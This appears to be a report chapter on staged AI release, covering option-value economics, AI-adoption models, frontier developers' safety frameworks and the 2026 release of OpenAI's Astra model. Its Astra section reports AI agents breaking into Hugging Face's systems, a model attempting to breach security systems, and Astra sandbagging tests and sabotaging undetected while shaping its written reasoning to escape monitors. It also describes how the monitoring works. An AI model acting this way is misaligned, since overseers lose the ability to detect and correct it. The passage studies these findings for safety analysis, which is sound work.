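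A hospital may struggle to return to its old way of working after an AI tool is removed, even if the tool itself is easy to remove. For example, a hospital might use an AI tool to put urgent scans at the top of the queue. Two years later, it might have cut its night staff, and its newest doctors might never have sorted the queue by hand. If the developer then found a fault, it could switch the tool off at once, but patients might wait longer than they did before the hospital bought it.

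*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect too much dependence of this kind. Its model includes the current benefit of AI assistance and the future value of people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Whoever adopts the assistance may value that ability, but it is worth more to society because other people benefit from it too. If assistance erodes the ability, the adopter will use more assistance than is best for society. Past a certain level of use, the ability can also collapse instead of declining gradually. The argument is purely mathematical and would not apply to a tool that improved its users' skills, but it suggests that a hospital could become too dependent while making a sensible decision for itself.

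### Option value

Economists developed the general argument for keeping options open while thinking about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development would destroy it permanently. Nobody knows exactly what the preserved area will be worth, but people may learn more later. Preserving it now lets them wait for that information before deciding whether to develop it, so preservation has value beyond its expected benefits.

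Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn, so a company that delays a release without learning anything gains none.

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

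The same mistake is easy to make with a product. Suppose a product yields 10 per period for two periods, has a 20% chance of also causing harm of 40 per period, and cannot be withdrawn once released. Its expected value is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 per period, so an immediate release is worth +4. But suppose the company could wait one period and learn from tests whether the product is harmful. It would give up the first period's gain and release the product only if it was harmless, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = +8. Waiting is worth twice as much, even though an immediate release looked profitable.

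*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Someone who badly needs a benefit now may be right not to wait for better information.

### A two-period example with staging

Now suppose the possible harm is 60 per period. The product still yields 10 per period and still has a 20% chance of being harmful, and both benefit and harm grow in proportion to the number of users. On average, it now loses 2 per period, since 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2.

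If the company releases the product to everyone and cannot withdraw it, the two periods are worth a total of −4. If the first period always reveals any harm and the company can then withdraw the product, the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the total is +6. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 10, which is enough to justify releasing a product that the company should otherwise never release.

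Next, suppose the company starts with 10% of users. The average loss in the first period is now only 0.2. If this stage always reveals the harm, the second period is again worth 8, for a total of +7.8.

If the stage reveals the harm only half the time, there is a 10% chance that the product is harmful but looks safe. In that case, the company releases it to everyone in the second period, at a net loss of 50. The second period is worth 8 − 0.1 × 50 = 3 on average, and the total falls to +2.8.

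| First period | Chance that it reveals the harm | Can the company withdraw the product? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release, then or later | – | – | 0 |
| Everyone | Certain | No | −4 |
| Everyone | Certain | Yes | +6 |
| 10% of users | Certain | Yes | +7.8 |
| 10% of users | One half | Yes | +2.8 |

If q is the probability that the 10% stage reveals the harm, the plan is worth 10q − 2.2, provided q is at least 0.2. When the company can withdraw a full release, the plan is better than releasing to everyone immediately only if q is above 0.82. If the company could not withdraw a full release, its alternative would be not to release at all, and the plan would be worthwhile whenever q was above 0.22. A first stage that only sometimes reveals the harm is therefore much more useful when the full release is irreversible.

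### Acemoglu and Lensman: wait and see

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector decides when, if ever, to switch from its old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

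Write N and O for the current quality of the new and old technologies. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck forever, which is the lost output of the old technology plus the damage the new one does beyond its own output. δ measures the damage, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

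If sectors can always switch back, η is zero and the right side disappears, so each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. The case for going slowly therefore depends entirely on irreversibility.

Under the formula, faster growth of the new technology eventually calls for slower adoption if the possible damage is large, because a more capable technology does more damage when misused. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

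Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption is this slow because society learns slowly in the model. After 20 years without a disaster, its estimate of the risk has fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

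In this model, society learns over time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They also acknowledge that early adoption might teach society something, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

### Gans: learning may require adoption

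*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a model with the same structure as the two-period example above, except that it reverses the assumption about learning. In the model, society discovers the harm only by using the technology, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of people exposed.

A 10% stage would then reveal the harm only 10% of the time. If it revealed nothing, the company's estimate of the risk would fall from 20% to about 18.4%. A full release is worthwhile only if that estimate is below 16.7%, so the company should stop anyway. It would have lost 0.2 on the stage without changing its decision. A 50% stage is worth +2, and an immediate full release is still worth +6. Gans therefore concludes that when adoption is reversible, society should adopt the technology fully or not at all.

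Results vary more when adoption is irreversible, and the chance to learn can either slow a release or justify one, depending on the probability of harm. With a 10% chance of harm, the product in the example is worth releasing in full even if the company expects to learn nothing. If it can learn, the best first stage is 90% of users, because holding back the other 10% protects them if the harm appears. This raises the expected value only slightly, from 8 for immediate full release to 8.05. With an 18% chance of harm, the product is worth releasing only if the company can learn more, and the best first stage is about 46% of users, with an expected value of about 1.1. At 20%, no first stage is worthwhile.

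Whether Acemoglu and Lensman or Gans give the better advice depends on the kind of harm. Gans's assumption is too pessimistic for harms that show up in single conversations, since a large service can collect half a million conversations a day from 1% of its traffic. It better fits harms that appear only when many people use a product. In schools, Gans's example, laboratory tests could show that AI makes assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss how teaching might adapt over time. Caution based on those tests could then delay a useful product.

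### Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles: testing and liability

Neither of these models has a developer who disagrees with society about the risk. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) first concluded that when harm is uncertain, mandatory testing or regulatory approval was not enough. If tests were cheap, combining mandatory tests with liability for harm came close to the best outcome. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) revised the paper and now favour testing followed by approval. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator limits the product to a test group, then either approves a wide release or orders the developer to withdraw it.

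Liability fails in the new version because developers are more optimistic than society. In the two-period example, a developer that must pay for all the harm might believe its chance is 5%, while society believes it is 20%. The developer values an immediate full release at 7 + 9.5 = 16.5 and a 10% stage that always reveals the harm at 0.7 + 9.5 = 10.2, so it skips the stage. By society's estimate, the stage is the better choice, worth 7.8 compared with 6 for the full release. If the developer shared that estimate, liability would lead it to choose the stage. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns.

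This result depends on whose estimate of the risk is used. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's estimate and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than society. If the developer in the example were right about the 5%, the mandatory test would delay a good product for most users.

The paper also assumes that the regulator can fully reverse the first release. It treats an irreversible release as a single, final decision, in which the regulator should permit products whose expected benefits exceed their costs and forbid the rest. This approach suits open weights, because a developer cannot publish them to only 10% of the world, but it is too strict for many hosted products. Even if the first 10% of users in the example could never give up the product, a stage that always revealed the harm would still be worth +6.8, because it would protect the other 90%.

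### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a speed limit that changes with evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In its model, a firm can expand a technology or hold it steady but never shrink it. The paper proposes that a regulator cap how far the firm may have expanded by each date and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology itself.

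The regulator does not need to know what the firm knows. A firm that stops below the cap does so because it has, or expects to get, information that makes caution worthwhile, and this caution also benefits the public. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than theirs. If there are finitely many possible levels of expansion, theirs is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to abandon later.

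The proof requires the firm's interests to roughly align with the public's. It allows for a firm that exaggerates the gains or bears only part of the losses, but not for one that profits from a technology that harms the public. A company whose harmful product sells well would expand up to the cap.

### "Release gradually, because we can go back"

Put together, these cases and models make it possible to examine a common argument for staged release. It needs five premises:

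1. A small release will reveal any serious harm.
2. The harm done by then will be small, or somebody can repair it.
3. The company will still be able to stop the release.
4. The company will choose to stop it.
5. Everyone can then return to how things were.

Small stages often miss harms that are rare, slow or visible only at scale. It is reasonable for the company to keep watching for these harms as the release grows, but it would then discover them only when many more people are exposed.

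A small release does little harm when harm is proportional to the number of users, as the two-period example assumes. That assumption is realistic for bad medical advice but wrong for an attack that needs only one person with access. If the example's harm were 60 even at the 10% stage, that stage would yield 1 − 12 = −11. Adding 8 for the second period gives a total of −3, even if the stage always revealed the harm and the company could always stop it. The company would do better not to release the product, unless it could choose first users who were unlikely to attack anyone.

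A company can shut down a model it hosts, but this may not stop what people were doing with it. If one developer closed its chatbot to schoolchildren, many could move to a competitor's chatbot or an open model. Withdrawal works best when the product offers something hard to find elsewhere, or when competitors withdraw theirs too.

A company that can withdraw a product may not want to. Meta dropped the image feature that used public Instagram accounts within days, but the feature was new and the rest of the product stayed up. Withdrawing a product after a year of successful expansion would cost far more revenue and anger far more customers, while outsiders might bear most of the harm from continuing. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator, too, may lose its reasons to carry out the policy it announced as a technology expands. It helps to write down the conditions for stopping before the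 product is released, provided that somebody has the power to enforce them.

Undoing a release also requires a usable alternative. Gans points out that by the time a harm appears, the dominant kind of AI may be so far ahead that no safer alternative is ready, and suggests funding several designs in advance. Individual users face the same problem. A slow rollout gives hospital staff more time to notice a tool's faults, but during that time they can also forget how to work without it. The hospital could run one shift a month without the tool to keep staff in practice, but it would have to keep paying for this, much as it pays to maintain a backup generator.

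## Risk levels and the criteria for releasing high-risk systems

Shadow runs, long pilots and written stop conditions take time and money, and a company that applied them all to every change would release very little. Companies therefore sort releases into risk levels and decide in advance what each level requires. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a University of Oxford memo, defines the levels by expected harm, which combines a harm's likelihood and severity. In its example, a company might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm but not a 95% chance, and a 1% chance of a serious harm but not a 5% chance.

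Nuclear and aviation engineers routinely estimate such probabilities, but AI developers often can't. They rely instead on a model's capabilities and what people use the product for, which are easier to observe.

### Levels based on ability and levels based on use

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. If a model has that ability, the developer must apply stronger safeguards under its policy, whatever the product's intended use. This suits general-purpose models, because a developer can test for an ability before release but can't foresee everything that millions of people will do with the model.

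A use-based risk level depends on what happens when the product goes wrong. A model that summarises text is low-risk in a newsletter app but high-risk when a surgeon relies on its summary of a patient's allergies. Uses in medicine, hiring, infrastructure and products for children are usually rated high-risk. One error in a hospital or a power grid can injure people, a rejected job applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and a child is less likely than an adult to recognise bad advice. Laws such as the EU's AI Act use similar classes.

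The same model can have different risk levels for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes stricter limits for users the company knows or predicts to be under 18. The limits cover subjects such as eating disorders, sexual content and emotional reliance. OpenAI also trained the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users.

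Caputo and colleagues point out that capability tests can miss dangerous skills in a model with uneven abilities, and that they show only the least a model can do. The tests also leave out the people who might misuse the model. A model that explains how to make a weapon adds more risk if many would-be attackers lack only the knowledge than if they also lack the materials. Risk levels based on a product's intended use fail when people use it for something else. For example, a homework helper built on a powerful model might also be able to write an attack on a bank's software.

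### What three developers count as dangerous

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind. The table compares the thresholds in three of these policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

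| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: helps novices make known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or completes the production cycle without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Higher threshold: replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. A lower level covers significant harm |
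| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal | No separate threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: fully automates the research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Substantially accelerates AI progress. Higher level: could replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
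| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (exploratory) |
| Acting against human control | Under study, with no threshold | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Lower level only: Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control |

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends on both a model's abilities and how it is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, so a model can cross it by being used for more important work. It is surprising that Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, since the company lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 only for a small group. Anthropic says that the policy covers only its highest-priority catastrophic risks and that it handles other concerns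 elsewhere.

OpenAI considers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also sets thresholds only where the harm would be immediate or nobody could feasibly repair it, so reversibility affects which dangers get a threshold. Google DeepMind considers reversibility when deciding how closely to guard a model's weights. For cyberattacks, it argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft, so the most expensive security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

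### The evidence that places a model in a level

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest a model may have reached a threshold. As with gpt-oss, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and gives it the best available tools. If the scores are high or hard to interpret, the company can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, so test scores alone don't determine the level.

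Google DeepMind runs similar tests but also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level. This leaves a margin in case models improve quickly between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and makes a response plan. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be just to update the alert threshold. Google can also judge whether AI is accelerating AI research by looking at its own rate of progress, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into this than it does.

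Anthropic no longer specifies which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which sets out test results, safeguards and remaining risks for all its public models and some internal ones. If it publicly releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it analyses that model separately.

### Safeguards and the rule for release

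At OpenAI's High level, the company must protect the model's weights from theft and must have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. To justify giving access, it can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A model at the High level for cyberattacks also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The 2025 framework doesn't specify those safeguards, and requires the company to halt further development until it has specified them.

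OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, objects that the framework commits OpenAI to little because it doesn't state how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

Google DeepMind treats a model below every threshold as acceptable to release. If a model passes a threshold, the remaining risk must be acceptable, and at a critical level the company also needs a safety case, a written argument that others can assess. The size of the release matters because a small private deployment may carry much less risk than a public one. For weapons and cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards only before it gives outsiders access. For internal use and further development, Google's rule is about securing the model's weights, while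 OpenAI's Critical level is stricter.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls for exempt users, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the report is adequate.

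All three policies allow a competitor's behaviour to affect the release decision. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead. Google lists the safeguards on other public models as one factor among several. Each exception makes sense on its own, since withholding a model achieves less when a similar one is freely available, but together they allow one careless release to weaken the standard at several companies.

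### Why Anthropic removed its commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

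The main stated reason is competition. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic (2026) adds that governments had moved slowly, and that one company may be unable to put some safeguards for future models in place alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

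Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor. Version 3.1, published in April, clarified that Anthropic might pause in other cases too, and the current text says the company "would strongly consider" doing so.

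The argument about competition is plausible, but every developer in a close race can make it. If they all do, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective problem and says the best solution is for outside bodies to decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic's policy offers less protection when competition is most dangerous.

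### Astra from first warning to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

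OpenAI was already tightening security because its agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Because the incident and the warning about Astra came close together, it is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the framework caused.

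The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had resumed smaller training runs, but its largest planned run and many other uses of Astra were still on hold.

The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which look at the model's reasoning and actions. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The company restarted the large run on 28 August.

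On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

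Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

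These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws. But the definition requires success in "many" critical systems, and the tests OpenAI described covered only a few kinds of software. OpenAI had to judge how far the results would generalise, and it chose the more cautious answer.

OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards were good enough for release. In its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a patient attacker could still get help. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about six times in ten. This calculation overstates the danger, because the product also has classifiers that block requests, and OpenAI can restrict suspicious accounts. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may also exaggerate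 the improvement. According to the system card, attacker models wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI also used prompts from an attacker not involved in Astra's training.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own by giving it very hard or impossible hacking tasks and leaving tempting security systems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests in one such setup, but Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

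OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. The company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work unrelated to security.

On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over the reasoning it writes down before answering, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

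OpenAI replies that Astra did these things largely under instruction, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring about Astra's normal behaviour. But monitoring is meant to protect people if that behaviour turns out to be worse than expected, and a model with bad intentions might well try to evade monitoring. Undetected underperformance matters less for Astra's cyber level, since a model that builds a working attack has shown that it can. It matters more when OpenAI places a model below a threshold because of low scores, so the framework calls for tests that overcome deliberate underperformance, or for a cautious estimate of the model's true capabilities.

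It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would otherwise halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards. In August 2026 it continued some of Astra's development while still working on the safeguards, and said it would revise the framework later. OpenAI could answer that Astra didn't formally reach Critical until 1 September, when the safeguards were ready. On that reading, its obligation to halt depends on when it chooses to designate a model Critical.

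### How product teams classify ordinary features

Product teams can classify a feature by how bad a failure would be, how many people it would affect and how easily someone could undo it, and few need to ask whether the feature could help someone build a weapon. Partnership on AI similarly bases its advice on a model's capabilities and how widely the developer releases it. It recommends limited trials of the most advanced models before full release.

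Suppose a software company is planning these two features:

| | Suggested subject lines for emails | Automatic rejection of job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Low: an awkward or misleading line | High: a lost job opportunity, possibly through discrimination |
| Reach | 20 million users | 200,000 applicants a month, through 300 employers |
| Reversibility | High: the user can edit the line before sending | Low: the employer may fill the job before anyone finds the mistake |
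| Release plan | Offline tests, a one-day canary, and a decision by the team itself | A shadow run, a pilot in which recruiters make the decisions, outside review, and written conditions for stopping |

Reach has to include everyone the feature affects. The hiring tool has only 300 customers, but most of the people it could harm are applicants, who never chose the product. The company could use the shadow run to check whether the tool rejects good applicants or rejects some groups more often than others.

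A team can let severity set a minimum risk level, which wide reach or poor reversibility can raise but nothing can lower. This is safer than scoring each factor from 1 to 4 and adding the scores, because low scores for the other factors can offset high severity. The subject lines might get 1 for severity, 4 for reach and 1 for difficulty of reversal, a total of 6. A tool that suggests drug doses in a single clinic, where a pharmacist checks every dose, might get 4, 1 and 1, which is also 6, even though a mistake that the pharmacist missed could kill someone.

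The risk level can also change with the design. If the hiring tool only ranked applicants and a recruiter read every application, recruiters could correct more of its mistakes. This would help only if they had time to disagree with the ranking, which the company could check by counting how often they disagreed. If the email feature started sending messages without the user's approval, the team would have to classify it again.

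### Thresholds that developers can change

The most common objection to the developers' frameworks is that the companies write the rules, judge their own compliance and can change the rules later. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk an important political question, which governments have so far left to companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes several of Google's changes but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

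OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is an example of such a change. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its framework but dropped it in April 2025, arguing that it didn't meet the new criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response didn't excuse the company from doing its part. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The document includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

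Defenders of the frameworks reply that developers have to revise rules they wrote before the technology existed. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the February rewrite. He writes that Anthropic could always change its policy and had said it might drop important commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses the company of breaking a contract, but it also means that outsiders should never have relied on the pause as if it were contractually binding.

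Some revisions have made the rules stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower levels for risks that are significant but not severe, and recommended stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. That same month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Other changes are harder to classify. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research. Under the revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace of progress constant. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in that case. A critic could reply that progress might accelerate suddenly once those obstacles disappeared.

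Timing and openness help distinguish a reasonable revision from a convenient one. Anthropic rewrote its policy before reaching the levels it thought it might be unable to meet, and published its reasons. A company that loosened a threshold after seeing a model's test results would deserve much more suspicion. Laws can help by requiring developers to publish their frameworks, as California's does, but publishing a rule doesn't ensure that it is strict enough.

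### Classifying uncertain results

Even an honest developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that the models would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

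The usual reply is to treat a doubtful model as if it had crossed. Anthropic did this when it applied stronger safeguards in cases where it was unsure, and OpenAI did it when it acted on "cannot rule out". The reasoning is easy to express. Suppose p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without the extra safeguards, and C is the cost of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth adding whenever

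p × L > C

For example, if the safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if the model is dangerous, the company should add them when p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 1%. The company can decide without settling whether the model is dangerous, because it only needs to know whether p is clearly below 1%, which is easier to establish for a weak model than for a strong one.

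Precaution is harder to sustain when it is more burdensome. A classifier that blocks questions about a few pathogens has little effect on most customers, while a long halt to development could make a company fall behind its competitors. As models improve, developers will also be able to rule out fewer dangers, so they will assign the highest level to more models, and the levels will become less useful for telling models apart. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty about the dangers was enough reason to add its own safeguards, but a weak argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

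### Weighing benefits against risks

The three developers treat benefits differently. OpenAI's rule is based on whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it doesn't list benefits as a reason to accept greater risk. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. Google DeepMind calls for proportionate mitigations, "balancing safety with innovation", and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

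A limit that ignores benefits can block a product that would have done more good than harm. Astra's ability to find flaws helps attackers, but it also lets defenders find the same flaws first. A month's delay holds back both groups, so whether it makes people safer depends on which group would have made better use of Astra during that month. If attackers already have other good tools, the delay may mainly hurt defenders.

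However, benefits are easy to exaggerate, because the company that estimates them also earns money from the release, while much of the risk falls on people who aren't its customers. Caputo and colleagues think developers should consider benefits, but only after they understand the potential harms. They also think researchers need better ways to measure benefits before anyone can compare the two reliably, and suggest numerical risk tiers would help by providing a common scale. This may be feasible for cyberattacks, because organisations already record incidents and losses. It would be much harder for loss of control, where the possible outcomes vary so widely that even the severity is difficult to estimate.

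## Giving selected users access first

Delaying a model's release keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each tried to avoid this by giving organisations that protect software first access to their models' strongest hacking abilities. Everyone else got the models later or with more safeguards.

### Chosen users and random users

Engineers choose the users for a canary release at random, so those users resemble the rest and allow a fair comparison. Vetted users are deliberately atypical, which can distort a trial's results. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 10% of harmless questions about software flaws, and that such a question comes up in 40% of security professionals' conversations but only 1% of the public's. The filter would interrupt 4% of the professionals' conversations and 0.1% of the public's. A trial with professionals alone would overstate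 the disruption to the public by a factor of 40.

Accepting this bias lets the developer give defenders time to repair flaws before anyone hostile has the same tool. The developer can also hold users accountable, because it knows who each one is, has agreed terms with them and can trace misuse to an organisation. A random 1% of users would include about 1% of the would-be attackers, and the developer would know little about any of them.

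Developers also choose early users for reasons unrelated to risk. According to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*, Google has recruited "power users" to try unreleased features of its Gemini app. Enthusiasts are good at finding bugs, but a developer shouldn't trust them with a hacking tool just because they are enthusiastic.

A company can combine the two methods by vetting organisations and then giving a new version to a random half of them. It can then compare the two halves fairly, but it still learns little about how the public would fare.

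### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

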